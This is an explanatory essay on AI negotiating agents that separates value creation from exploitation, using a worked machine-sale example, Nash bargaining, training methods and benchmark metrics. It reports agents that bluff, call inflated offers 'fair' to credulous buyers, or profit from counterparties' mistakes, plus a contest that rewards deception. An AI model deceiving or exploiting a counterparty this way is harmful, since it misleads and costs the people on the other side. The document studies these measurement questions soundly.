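# Exploiting a counterparty versus creating value: two kinds of skill in negotiating, persuading and trading AI agents

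## How deals create and divide value, and how agents learn to make them

A negotiating agent is a program that bargains with a counterparty on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Many now run on large language models, and companies have begun to use them in sales, procurement and contract work. Developers can train an agent to get better deals, and several research groups did so in 2026. But when a trained agent gets a better deal than an untrained one, the size of its gain is not enough to identify the source of the improvement. The agent may have found terms that suit both sides better, or saved a sale that would otherwise have fallen through. It may also have moved money from the counterparty to its principal, either by hard but honest bargaining or by exploiting the counterparty's ignorance or mistakes.

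Telling these cases apart takes a handful of concepts from the economics of bargaining, and an example with numbers.

### Dividing a surplus

Suppose a seller can supply a machine at a cost of 60, the machine is worth 100 to a buyer, and neither side has another offer. The seller's reservation price, or walk-away price, is the lowest it will accept, 60, and the buyer's is the highest it will pay, 100. These prices depend on each side's alternatives. If the buyer could get the same machine elsewhere for 90, it would pay no more than 90 here, even though the machine is worth 100 to it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a negotiation benchmark that draws on business-school cases, therefore measures each side's gain relative to the best it could do without a deal.

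The two sides can agree on any price between their walk-away prices, 60 for the seller and 100 for the buyer. At a price p in that range, the seller gains p − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − p, so their total gain, the joint surplus, is always 40. A price of 80 gives each side 20, while a price of 95 gives the seller 35 and the buyer 5. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had language models haggle over consumer goods in a simulator. They write the surplus as b − s, the buyer's walk-away price minus the seller's, and score a seller by its share, (p − s)/(b − s), which here is one half at a price of 80 and seven-eighths at 95.

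Sometimes the range is empty. If the machine cost 110 to supply, no price would suit both sides and the right outcome would be no deal. About 35% of the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues generated are of this type, since an agent that closes every negotiation will eventually close one at a loss. Rowe's *More Terms in Negotiation*, a teaching sheet from MIT, adds that an empty range rules out a settlement unless somebody's walk-away price changes. An agent that persuades a buyer to value the machine more highly changes the buyer's walk-away price, and what the buyer now believes may be true or false.

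### Enlarging it

Haggling over price alone moves the surplus from one side to the other, or loses it if the talks fail. If the two sides also discuss delivery, they can increase the surplus. Early delivery costs the seller 5 and is worth 25 to the buyer, so adding it to the deal raises the joint surplus from 40 to 60. A price of 95 then gives each side 30.

| Delivery | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Joint surplus |
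|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Standard | 95 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Early | 95 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Early | 100 | 35 | 25 | 60 |

Suppose a seller's agent used to agree to standard delivery at a price of 80, and training raises its profit from 20 to 35. The agent might now charge 95 for the same delivery, so that the extra 15 comes entirely from the buyer. Or it might offer early delivery at 100, which also leaves the buyer 5 better off than before. A score that counts only the seller's profit is the same in both cases.

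A deal is Pareto efficient when no available alternative would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Once early delivery is possible, neither standard-delivery deal is efficient, because the parties could add early delivery, raise the price by any amount between 5 and 25, and both gain. Efficiency does not determine how the parties divide the value. Early delivery at 124 is as efficient as early delivery at 95, although it leaves the buyer a gain of only 1.

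Value creation means raising the joint surplus without passing the cost to outsiders, either by finding better terms or by closing a worthwhile deal that the parties would have missed. Value claiming means obtaining a larger share of a given joint surplus, by fair or unfair means. The condition about outsiders is needed because the joint surplus covers only the two parties. If the seller delivers early by delaying another customer, who loses 30, the parties' surplus rises by 20 but the three together are 10 worse off. Many moves both create and claim value. The agent that goes from standard delivery at 80 to early delivery at 100 adds 20 to the surplus and keeps 15 of it.

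Early delivery creates value because the two sides weigh it differently. The same is true in the hiring cases that Zhu and colleagues use, where a recruiter and a candidate give different weights to the start date, the office and the signing bonus, so each can concede on what matters less to it. Another of their cases relies on a difference in beliefs. An inventor licensing a compound to a firm is more confident than the firm that regulators will approve it. Suppose the inventor puts the chance at 60% and the firm at 20%. By their own estimates, a bonus of 10 million payable on approval is then worth 6 million to the inventor and costs the firm 2 million, so it appears to create 4 million. But the bonus only moves money between them, whatever the regulators decide, and the two estimates cannot both be right. This kind of surplus would shrink if the parties pooled what they knew, while the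 surplus from early delivery would remain.

To find such trades, each side has to reveal something about what it values, and the other side can use that information to demand more. A buyer who says that early delivery is worth 25 makes the trade possible, but the seller can then charge 24 for it. This tension is known as the negotiator's dilemma. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained a buying agent, uses the term for the choice between claiming as much as possible and leaving enough overlap for a deal. A partial solution, which Harvard's Program on Negotiation recommends, is to make several offers at once that are all worth the same to the party making them. The seller in the example could offer standard delivery at 80 or early delivery at 85. The seller gains 20 either way, and the buyer can pick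 early delivery without disclosing how much it is worth to them.

### What theory predicts

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, worked out what deal two bargainers would reach if they were rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. Nash set conditions that any reasonable answer should meet, among them that no other deal would make both parties better off and that parties in symmetrical positions gain equally. The only deal that meets all the conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two gains, each measured from the no-deal outcome. With standard delivery that product is (p − 60)(100 − p), which peaks at a price of 80 with a value of 400. With early delivery it is (p − 65)(125 − p), which peaks at 95 with a value of 900. The Nash solution therefore includes early delivery and gives each side a gain of 30.

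Whenever the parties can pay each other freely, the same method applies. They choose the terms with the largest total gain, then use the price to split it equally. Barter can involve wasteful transfers. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap small possessions, and the solution leaves Bill 12 better off and Jack 5. Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, because he has no cash to pay for Jack's pen. If the figures were sums of money and the two could pay each other, Bill would keep the ball, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and each would gain 9.

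The equal split depends on both sides having equal skill and full knowledge. An agent that regularly takes much more than half has some advantage over its counterparties, but Nash's theory gives no way to tell whether that advantage is patience, better information or deceit.

Negotiators also rarely have full knowledge of each other's values. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when each side's value is private and the possible values overlap, no voluntary, self-financing mechanism can in general secure every worthwhile trade. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, even the best mechanism completes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. A pair of agents that misses some worthwhile deals has therefore not necessarily negotiated badly, since private information can prevent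 such deals.

### From language model to negotiating agent

The simplest way to turn a language model into a negotiator is prompting, in which a developer writes instructions and leaves the model unchanged. In the simulator of Bergemann and colleagues, the instructions include the agent's role, its walk-away price, the formula for its gain, and suggested tactics such as an aggressive opening offer followed by measured concessions. At each turn, the model writes private reasoning, hidden from the counterparty, and then issues commands to make an offer, answer one, send a message, look up past prices or quit. Binding offers are sent separately from messages, so a program can compute both sides' gains, which later training depends on, without guessing whether a price in a message was a commitment.

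Prompted models have tended to be soft bargainers. Liu and colleagues found that existing models, acting as buyers, often put agreement ahead of price by giving in within the first few turns, disclosing their limits or exceeding their own budgets. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model, which typically opened with an offer close to the most it could pay. Bergemann and colleagues attribute such failures to earlier training that favours fluent, agreeable text over sustained pursuit of a goal.

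A developer can also change the model by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate examples. Bergemann and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 negotiate with itself, filtered the transcripts, and trained two smaller Qwen3 models to produce each turn from everything before it. The smaller models learned DeepSeek-R1's firmness. Their share of the surplus roughly doubled in most conditions, but when the larger of the two sold to GPT-4.1, the proportion of worthwhile deals it closed fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. It claimed more of each deal it made, but seller and buyer together created less value because they made fewer deals.

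Reinforcement learning replaces the transcript to copy with a score to raise. The agent plays out a group of negotiations from the same starting point and a program scores each outcome. An update to the model then makes the moves in the better negotiations more likely and the moves in the worse ones less likely. In the common variant called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the strength of the push for an outcome with reward R is

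A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the seller in the example gains 10, 20, 35 and 35 in four practice negotiations, earning one 35 by charging 95 for standard delivery and the other by offering early delivery at 100. The average gain is 25. An own-profit reward, a training signal that counts only the trained agent's gain, gives both of the better outcomes the same positive push, about 0.94.

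Most published rewards are of this type. Liu and colleagues reward their buyer with the fraction of the surplus it keeps, zero for a deadlock, and −1 if it offers more than its budget. Since their negotiations cover only price, there are no other terms, such as early delivery, for the buyer to discover. It can improve by paying less, closing more of the worthwhile deals or refusing bad ones. Bergemann and colleagues also restrict the talks to price, and note that delivery terms or warranties would give agents a chance to create value by trading across issues.

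In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained language models of four sizes to act as sellers, negotiating contracts with 7 to 10 issues where each side sees only its own priorities. The seller's reward is its own result, on a scale from its worst feasible contract to its best, minus small penalties for malformed or drawn-out negotiations. A seller can raise its reward by conceding what matters little to it in return for what matters more, or just by pressing harder on price. Tabacof and Joglekar also track the sum of both sides' results, but it isn't part of the reward. Failing to agree scores lower than even the seller's worst contract, so training never gives the seller a reason to walk away.

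All three groups trained their agents against partners that do not learn. Bergemann and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because a fixed partner makes it easier to trace a reward to the moves that earned it, and because two models that learn together can settle into degenerate routines. The usual alternative, self-play, carries that risk because the partner is a copy of the agent and improves along with it. But an agent trained against a fixed partner may learn one opponent's quirks. Liu and colleagues trained their buyer against an untrained copy of its own starting model, and kept it from learning to profit from a seller's mistake by blocking any turn in which the seller went below its cost. Tabacof and Joglekar trained against two OpenAI models and then tested against two buyers absent from training, one of them from another company.

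Tests involve the same choice of partner. A model negotiates with a copy of itself in mirror play and with a different model in cross-play. Zhu and colleagues use mirror play to measure how much surplus a model can find and cross-play to rank models by the share they take. In mirror play the same model gets both shares of every deal, so its average share is one half however skilled it is, and the informative results are the size of the surplus and the number of deals missed. Cross-play shows which model takes more, but the final split does not show how. A buyer left with 5 when it might have had 20 may have understood its position and conceded, or it may have misread the offer. Misreading makes exploitation possible, meaning a gain that depends on a weakness in the counterparty's knowledge or reasoning and leaves the counterparty worse off than a competent one would be.

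## What it means to exploit a counterparty

To exploit people, in the usual philosophical sense, is to take unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) starts from that definition, but adds that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence. The word can therefore condemn a gain or just describe how it came about. Measuring exploitation in a negotiating agent first requires a definition of the descriptive sense that is precise enough to apply to a transcript and two payoffs.

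The definition has to classify two more deals for the machine. In both, delivery is standard and the seller's cost is still 60, but the buyer has misread the specifications and overvalues the machine, which is worth 100. In the first deal, the buyer expects it to be worth 130, so a price of 95 looks like an even split, with 35 for each side. The seller does gain 35, but the buyer gains only 5. In the second, the buyer expects 150, so a price of 105 looks just as even, but the buyer loses 5.

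| Delivery | What the buyer expects the machine to be worth | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 (correct) | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Standard | 130 | 95 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Standard | 150 | 105 | 45 | −5 | 40 |
| Early | 125 (correct) | 95 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Neither the price nor the joint surplus shows whether a deal is exploitative. The joint surplus is 40 whether or not the buyer understands what it is buying, and the price is 95 both in a deal that depends on a mistake and in the early-delivery deal, which suits both sides.

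### Transfers and losing deals

A gain that only moves value from one side to the other may not be exploitation. Alan Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, collects sixteen definitions. One of them, by Tormey, compares exploitation to a zero-sum game in which the exploiter gains what the other party loses. This description fits both deals with the misinformed buyer, but it also fits ordinary haggling, as when a seller talks a fully informed buyer up from 80 to 85.

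The definition also leaves out cases in which the joint surplus changes. Suppose the seller adds early delivery and charges 110 to the buyer who overrates the machine. The surplus rises to 60, but the buyer gains only 15, half of what an informed buyer would gain from early delivery at 95. Exploitation can also destroy value. If the machine is really worth 50 to a buyer who expects 100, a sale at 80 gains the seller 20 and costs the buyer 30. In *Exploitative Innovation*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2016) model markets with hidden charges and find that a whole industry can survive by selling a product that costs more to make than it is worth to its customers.

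A stricter definition requires the counterparty to end up worse off than with no deal. Philosophers call this harmful exploitation, and a program can check for it from the payoffs. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between language models and found that the weakest tier accepted contracts worse than no deal in 19.2% of them, compared with 0.0% to 0.6% for mid-tier and flagship models. They recommend an automatic profit check for agents built on the weaker models. Such a check would block the sale at 105 but pass the one at 95, although the buyer makes the same kind of mistake in both. A losing contract also doesn't prove exploitation, since a model can accept one through its own arithmetic error when the other side has gained nothing unusual. A reasonable gamble can turn out badly too, so the comparison with no deal has to use what the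 parties could have known when they agreed.

### The search for a fair price

Most of the philosophical debate concerns deals that benefit both sides. In Wertheimer's example, a blizzard hits a town and the hardware store raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30. A buyer who pays $30 still prefers the shovel to the money. If the store exploits this buyer, the deal must leave the buyer better off than no deal but worse off than a fair one. Wertheimer calls such cases mutually advantageous exploitation. The sale at 95 fits this description, since it leaves the misinformed buyer 5 better off than walking away and 15 worse off than an informed buyer. This definition of exploitation depends on what a fair deal would be.

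Dividing the surplus equally, the obvious standard for a fair price, gives a strange result in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9% of the surplus and so, by this standard, is exploiting the seller. Nash's solution does no better when misfortune has shaped the walk-away prices. In another case from the same entry, a robbed traveller needs cash at once and has only a phone to sell. With more time it might fetch $1,000, but the only buyer at hand will pay at most $200, and the traveller will now take $100. The Nash price is $150, which splits the remaining surplus evenly without adjusting for the robbery.

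Wertheimer himself proposes that the fair price is the one informed and unpressured parties would reach in a hypothetical competitive market. The idea is old. Locke held in 1661 that a merchant may charge more for corn in a town near famine, where everyone pays the higher price, but may not charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. Shovels and anchors have a market price that is easy to find, but an individually negotiated contract may not have one. If many sellers could supply the machine at 60, competition would push the price down towards 60, and even 80 would be unfair to the buyer. If there were only one machine and many buyers valued it at 100, the price would approach 100, and 95 would be a bargain.

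Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, objects to Wertheimer's two conditions. Information is worth money, so people who invest in it may deserve a return. Some pressure is also innocent, since a buyer who skipped breakfast will pay more for an apple without being wronged. Ferguson also raises a problem for every account that equates exploitation with an unfair price. A bus ticket costs $5 every day, but its value to the passenger changes with the weather and the day's appointments, so a price that divided the gains fairly would have to change too. Because the price stays fixed, most rides would be unfair to either the passenger or the company, and usually nobody would know which. Almost everyone would then be an exploiter or a victim several times a day.

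Ferguson's remedy is to also require that the exploiter either believes the gain wrongs the other party or is culpably unaware that it does. This narrows the definition but is hard to apply to software, because payoffs do not show what an agent believes, and the blame for a bad deal may lie with the agent's principal or developer.

Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, argues that the wrong in an exploitative deal begins with something that invalidates consent, such as fraud, coercion or pressure that disrupts deliberation, rather than with the price. In Ferguson's example, an owner who could sell an old smartwatch online for a fair $75 may instead let a neighbour have it for $20, or give it away. If valid consent makes the gift permissible, Ferguson reasons, it should also make an unfairly low price permissible. Fraud is the clearest case of exploitation on this view, because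 the lie both invalidates the consent and makes the bad price possible. By Ferguson's own account, most philosophers disagree and locate the wrong in the unfair division. But even they would judge a price of 95 differently once they knew that the buyer had accepted it by mistake.

### Repairing the weakness

Under the remaining definition, a gain is exploitative if it depends on a weakness in the counterparty and would vanish if somebody repaired the weakness. In a similar definition by Hill, which Wertheimer lists, an exploitative offer creates or uses a psychological vulnerability that disturbs the other person's ability to reason. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, also defines exploitation as taking advantage of a vulnerability, and denies that it is wrong by definition.

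In a model by Heidhues and colleagues, firms sell similar products at an upfront price plus an additional charge, such as an overdraft fee or expensive printer cartridges. Naive customers ignore the charge when they choose. One firm can invest in either improving its product or raising its hidden charge. If nothing limits how far firms can cut the upfront price, a $10 improvement that rivals cannot copy earns almost $10 per customer, and so does a $10 increase in the hidden charge. If a firm corrects the customers' mistake by telling them about the charges, which is called "unshrouding", firms have to compete on the total price. The profit from the hidden charge then disappears, but customers will still pay extra for a better product.

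Improving a product and developing a new hidden charge stop being equally profitable when firms cannot pass all their income from hidden charges back to customers through a lower upfront price. Heidhues and colleagues argue that this is the case for credit cards and bank accounts. If every rival can copy the firm, an improvement then earns it nothing, but a hidden charge still raises its margin. Rivals that copy the charge also become less willing to tell customers about it, because they profit when customers don't know.

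In the machine example, the repair is to tell the buyer that the machine is worth 100. The price then falls from 95 to 80, and the seller loses the extra 15. By contrast, telling the buyer everything about early delivery doesn't change the seller's gain of 30. The definition at the end of the previous section combines this test with a second test, whether the counterparty is worse off than a competent one would be.

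A competent counterparty is informed, attentive and able to refuse a bad deal. Being informed means knowing what ordinary diligence would reveal about the goods and the market. It does not require knowing the other side's walk-away price, because then every profit from private information would count as exploitation. Being able to refuse means being able to turn down any deal that is worse than walking away, which a party can do even when its alternatives are poor.

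### Comparing two counterparties

The definition suggests a thought experiment that an evaluator could partly carry out. Take the trained agent and a reference agent, for example the same model before training, and let each negotiate with the actual counterparty and with a competent one. If G is the agent's gain, the quantity of interest is

D = [G(trained, actual) − G(reference, actual)] − [G(trained, competent) − G(reference, competent)].

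The first bracket is how much training improves the agent's results against the actual counterparty, and the second is how much it improves them against a competent one. If the improvement comes from the actual counterparty's weakness, it should shrink or disappear against a competent one, and D will be positive.

In the table below, the reference agent sells standard delivery at 80 to everyone, including buyers who overrate the machine. In the last two rows, early delivery is also available. A competent buyer would ask for it and get it at 95 from either agent, but the actual buyer has overlooked it.

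| What the trained agent does | Extra gain from actual buyer | Extra gain from competent buyer | D | Actual buyer's gain | Competent buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges 95 to a buyer who expects 130 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Charges 105 to a buyer who expects 150 | 25 | 0 | 25 | −5 | 20 |
| Holds out for 85 from any buyer | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Proposes early delivery at 95 to a buyer who overlooked it | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
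| Proposes early delivery at 103 to the same buyer | 18 | 0 | 18 | 22 | 30 |

D is correct for the first three rows. It is positive when the seller profits from the buyer's error and zero when the seller bargains equally hard with everybody.

The fourth row shows a case where this measure fails. The trained agent gains 10 more from the inattentive buyer by pointing out a trade that the buyer had missed. It gains nothing extra from a competent buyer, who would have asked for early delivery anyway. D is therefore 10, even though the inattentive buyer's gain has also risen, from 20 to 30, the same as a competent buyer's. An agent that helps weak counterparties find better deals will look like an exploiter to an evaluator who considers only the agent's own gains.

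Whether an agent has exploited a counterparty depends on how the counterparty's payoff compares with what a competent one would have received. In the fourth row, the actual buyer does as well as the competent one, so there is no exploitation. In the fifth, the buyer is 2 better off than with the reference agent, but 8 worse off than a competent buyer who insisted on 95. That deal creates 20 of value, and the agent takes 8 from the buyer because the buyer was inattentive. The value of 18 for D combines value creation and exploitation.

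D can also miss exploitation that existed before training. If the reference agent already charges 95 to the buyer who expects 130, training has added nothing and D is zero, but the buyer's shortfall is still 15. A shortfall alone doesn't prove exploitation either. If neither side thinks of early delivery, an inattentive buyer gains 20 where a competent one would gain 30, but the seller also gains 20 instead of 30, so neither side has profited from the inattention. An evaluator needs to find both that the agent earns more because the counterparty is weak and that the counterparty earns less.

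### Hard cases

A firm opening offer is ordinarily hard bargaining. A seller who opens at 98 and concedes slowly may reach 85 with a buyer who knows the machine is worth 100 to them and prefers a gain of 15 to a longer argument. The same offer can become exploitation if the buyer takes the opening figure as evidence of what the machine is worth. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gives an example from bargaining between language models. A seller that would accept $1.29 offers an item at $1.95, which it calls a "fair price", to a buyer that does not know the seller's limit. The price alone, about 51% above that limit, is only an ambitious offer. Calling it fair invites the buyer to stop checking, and any extra gain from doing so depends on the buyer's credulity.

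Knowledge gained through research is a harder case. Suppose a buyer's agent discovers, after weeks of study, a new use that makes the machine worth 200 to its principal, and buys it for 80. A seller who knew about the new use could have asked for 130, the midpoint between 60 and 200, so part of the buyer's gain depends on the seller's ignorance. This is not exploitation, because a competent seller knows what ordinary diligence reveals, which does not include a customer's private research, and would also have sold at 80. It would be exploitation if repairing a weakness meant telling each side everything, but under that standard there would be much less reason to look for new uses. If the agent instead notices that the seller has left a zero off a price list and buys at that price, it is exploiting the seller, because a competent seller would have caught the error. Many cases lie between these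 two, and people can reasonably disagree about how much diligence to expect, particularly where one side's agent can read a thousand documents in the time the other side needs for one.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests for "information asymmetry exploitation", in which an agent uses privileged knowledge of a counterpart's constraints to anchor its offers and extract as much surplus as it can. In the test, a supplier knows the purchaser's maximum price. Suppose the seller in the machine example learned that the buyer's limit was 100 and held out for 99. If a buyer who knew of the leak would refuse 99 and settle at a lower price, the seller's gain depended on the actual buyer's not knowing. The seller's advantage is bargaining power if the informed buyer would still pay 99. Knowing what the other side wants can also serve both parties,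 and *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) treats such knowledge as a way to find trades across the terms of a contract.

A counterparty with no alternative may understand its situation completely. Wertheimer gives the example of a surgeon who offers a life-saving operation for a reasonable fee. The patient cannot sensibly refuse, but the surgeon does not exploit the patient. Philosophers disagree about cases where the fee is unreasonable. Goodin holds that people have a duty to protect the vulnerable, whatever made them vulnerable. Vrousalis describes a passer-by who will help someone out of a pit only for a million euros, and argues that the wrong is domination, whether or not the price is unfair. Ferguson replies that if only the price changes, and the rescuer asks for a fair fee, the case no longer seems exploitative, so it was the unfair price that made it exploitative.

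Under the definition used here, the desert water seller does not exploit the hiker, because the hiker makes no mistake and a perfectly competent hiker would pay the same $1,000. Ordinary usage is broader. *What exploitation is* (Ferguson, 2026) reports an experiment on how people use the word, and the results favoured accounts that combine unequal outcomes with imbalances of power, especially where people have unmet needs. The definition used here does not make the water seller's price acceptable, but it separates two problems that need different remedies. Better information would have helped the misinformed machine buyer but would not help the hiker, who needs a second seller.

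A seller may also bluff, telling an informed buyer that it cannot go below 90 when its limit is 60. Lawyers' own rules largely tolerate this kind of false statement. A competent buyer expects such claims, discounts this one and still pays 80. A credulous buyer pays 95, and the extra 15 is exploitation because it depends on the buyer's credulity. Even a skilled buyer who cannot verify the limit may rationally give the claim some weight and pay 83. An evaluator would count the extra 3 as exploitation if it assumed that a competent buyer knew the seller's true limit, but not if it assumed that the buyer was merely sceptical.

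Deception and exploitation can occur separately or together. A seller who bluffs attempts deception, but doesn't exploit a competent buyer who ignores the bluff. A seller who notices that a buyer has misread the specifications, and makes the sale without saying so, can exploit the buyer without deceiving them. Outright fraud involves both. In Wertheimer's example, a car dealer winds the odometer back from 90,000 miles to 50,000, creating the weakness that the dealer then profits from.

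### Exploiting an opponent in a game

A win at chess or poker often satisfies both parts of the definition. The winner's gain depends on an opponent's errors, and the loser does worse than a competent player would have. This is exploitation in the descriptive sense, and there is usually nothing wrong with it, because both players entered a contest meant to find out who makes fewer mistakes.

Game theorists use "exploit" in this sense and define it precisely. In a two-player zero-sum game, each side has an equilibrium strategy that guarantees it a certain average result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. A flawless opponent can hold the player to that value, so it serves as the benchmark for play against a competent counterparty, and anything above it comes from the opponent's errors. Playing the equilibrium is safe but can miss further gains. *The Optimal Strategy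 against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) gives the usual reason for departing from it, which is that real opponents often have patterns a player can profit from.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the trade-off between exploiting an opponent and staying safe from exploitation. If a win earns a point and a loss costs one, a player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability averages 0 points per round against any opponent. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. Always playing paper is the best response. It wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points per round. But an opponent that notices can switch to scissors and win every round. It may have played rock as bait, which Sandholm calls the get-taught-and-exploited problem.

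Research on safe opponent exploitation limits this risk. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) starts from a strategy with a guaranteed result v and permits only strategies x that satisfy

W(x) ≥ v − ρ,

where W(x) is the average result of x against the worst possible opponent and ρ is the loss the player is willing to risk. With ρ = 0.1 in rock-paper-scissors, the player can move ten percentage points of probability from scissors to paper. This earns 0.05 per round against the opponent who favours rock, and loses at most 0.1 per round on average against anyone.

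Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms, which *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) summarises, go further and never risk the value of the game. They rely on "gifts", which are opponent's errors that give the player more than that value even while it plays safely. The player can then risk this surplus. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, since playing each move a third of the time earns exactly 0 on average against any opponent, but many richer games do. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), an agent watches how often its opponent makes each move, proposes a strategy to take advantage, and adopts it only as far as a computed worst-case loss allows.

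All these safeguards protect the exploiter. The formula has no term for the opponent's welfare, and adding one would not help in a zero-sum game, because whatever one side gains the other loses. In a negotiation, the best response to a flawed counterparty can either take value from it or create new value. A seller's best response is to raise the price if the buyer overrates the machine, and to propose early delivery if the buyer has overlooked it. The price of early delivery may leave the buyer better or worse off than before. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends robust exploitation to games that are not zero-sum by assuming that each opponent follows a predicted strategy with some probability. The methods can then be used in bargaining, but they still maximise one side's result, so a negotiating agent trained to find best responses will help its counterparty only when that also improves its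 own result.

### Does all skill exploit some weakness?

A sceptic may find the distinction between exploiting a counterparty and creating value naive. By Nash's reasoning, an agent that regularly takes more than half the surplus must have something its counterparties lack. If profiting from what others lack is exploitation, then training an agent to bargain well means training it to exploit them.

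Some skill is worth at least as much when the counterparty is competent. For example, when a seller offers early delivery, a buyer that understands its own schedule will recognise the value of the offer sooner and is less likely to reject it. *Using Information about Naivete to Price Discriminate* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2014) finds a similar distinction in consumer markets. In its model, giving sellers more information about customers always raises total welfare when those customers are rational, but can lower it when the information reveals which customers are naive.

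An agent can also claim a larger share without confusing its counterparty. In Liang and Xu's experiments, how patient an agent was instructed to be accounted for 90% of the explained variance in how the surplus was divided. Bargaining theory predicts that patience wins a larger share even against a perfectly rational opponent, because delay makes a deal worth less to that opponent. When a developer makes an agent more patient than its principal, this is somewhat like bluffing, but the agent will in fact wait, so a counterparty that concedes because it expects a long delay has judged the situation correctly.

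The bus passenger is also not being exploited under this definition. The $5 fare may be higher or lower than a fair split of the gains would make it, but the passenger knows the fare and what the ride is worth. The definition requires a weakness in knowledge or reasoning, so an unfair price alone doesn't count as exploitation.

The sceptic is right that competence is a matter of degree. No buyer is perfectly informed, and almost every deal would show some shortfall against a high enough standard. So it is more useful to ask how much a counterparty lost through its weakness than whether it was exploited at all. The buyer who expected 130 lost 15, the one who expected 150 lost 25, and the one who paid 103 for early delivery lost 8. These amounts depend on which competent buyer the evaluator chooses for comparison. Comparison with a professional purchaser who has a day to prepare will give different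 results from comparison with a consumer who has ten minutes, so two evaluators can disagree about the same transcript without either being wrong.

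## How benchmarks measure value created and value taken

Few negotiation benchmarks compare what a counterparty gained with what a competent one would have gained. Most run many negotiations and report some of the following: the agent's own payoff, its share of the surplus, the joint surplus, the proportion of talks that end in a deal, breaches of a walk-away price, how often the agent lies, and how its counterparties rate it. The choice of measure can change which agent ranks first, since the agent that earns the most for itself may not create the most joint surplus.

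### What each metric captures

The sale of the machine shows how this can happen.

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Joint surplus | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard delivery at 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Standard delivery at 95, buyer expects 130 | 35 | 5 | 40 | 87.5% |
| Standard delivery at 105, buyer expects 150 | 45 | −5 | 40 | 112.5% |
| Early delivery at 95 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
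| Early delivery at 100 | 35 | 25 | 60 | 58% |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

If sellers are scored by their own payoff, charging 105 scores highest, although the buyer loses money, and the two outcomes that earn the seller 35 tie. Scoring by share of the surplus breaks the tie in favour of the seller that profited from a mistake. Early delivery at 95 raises the surplus from 40 to 60 and leaves each side 10 better off than standard delivery at 80. The seller's share is half in both cases, so its score doesn't change. Joint surplus is higher with early delivery but doesn't measure how the parties divide the gain. Readers can calculate all three numbers if a benchmark publishes both sides' payoffs.

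A high deal rate is good only if the deals are worth making. Zhu and colleagues screened language models with a land sale in which the buyer insists on complete freedom to use the site and the seller will sell only if its present use continues. No price can resolve this conflict, so the right result is no deal. Of the 232 models that ran reliably, 149 walked away in all six attempts, and the other 83 made a deal at least once.

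Average scores also depend on whether failed talks are counted. Suppose a seller holds out for 95 with well-informed buyers and half of them leave. Its average gain is 35 per completed deal but only 17.5 per negotiation, which is less than the 20 it would earn by selling to everyone at 80. The average joint surplus falls from 40 to 20. A benchmark that averages only completed deals will rate this seller above one that sells to everyone at 80, because it leaves out the surplus lost when buyers walk away.

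Counting breaches of the walk-away price catches only losing deals. Zhu and colleagues report how often each model keeps to its own limit. Most models did so every time, and the weakest, ERNIE 4.5, did so in 95% of cases. This measures whether a model is easy to exploit. To measure whether it exploits others, an evaluator would have to count how often the model's counterparties breach their limits.

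Lies are harder to count, because somebody has to compare each statement with what the speaker privately knew. Evaluators usually have another language model do this. The resulting lie rate includes bluffs that a competent counterparty would ignore, but omits cases where a seller notices that a buyer has misread the specifications and keeps quiet. Some contests treat deception as part of the skill. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, a long-running competition for negotiating programs, describes a challenge in which an agent's reward depends partly on the agreement and partly on how well it deceives its opponent.

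A counterparty's rating reflects how well it thinks it did. The buyer who expects the machine to be worth 130 and pays 95 believes it gained as much as the seller, so it has no reason to complain. An informed buyer who pays 90 after bargaining with a tough but honest seller may well give a worse rating, although it actually gained twice as much as the first buyer.

### Surplus in mirror play

PieArena, first posted in February 2026, reports more of these metrics than any other benchmark. In its business-school cases, a formula representing each side's interests gives that side an exact payoff for every contract. The two sides exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds. After screening, 13 models took part in more than 25,000 negotiations. The researchers also collected 167 sessions involving business-school students at the end of a negotiation course: 23 between pairs of students, 89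 in which a student sold a small property to GPT-5, and 55 in which a student and GPT-5 negotiated a job offer.

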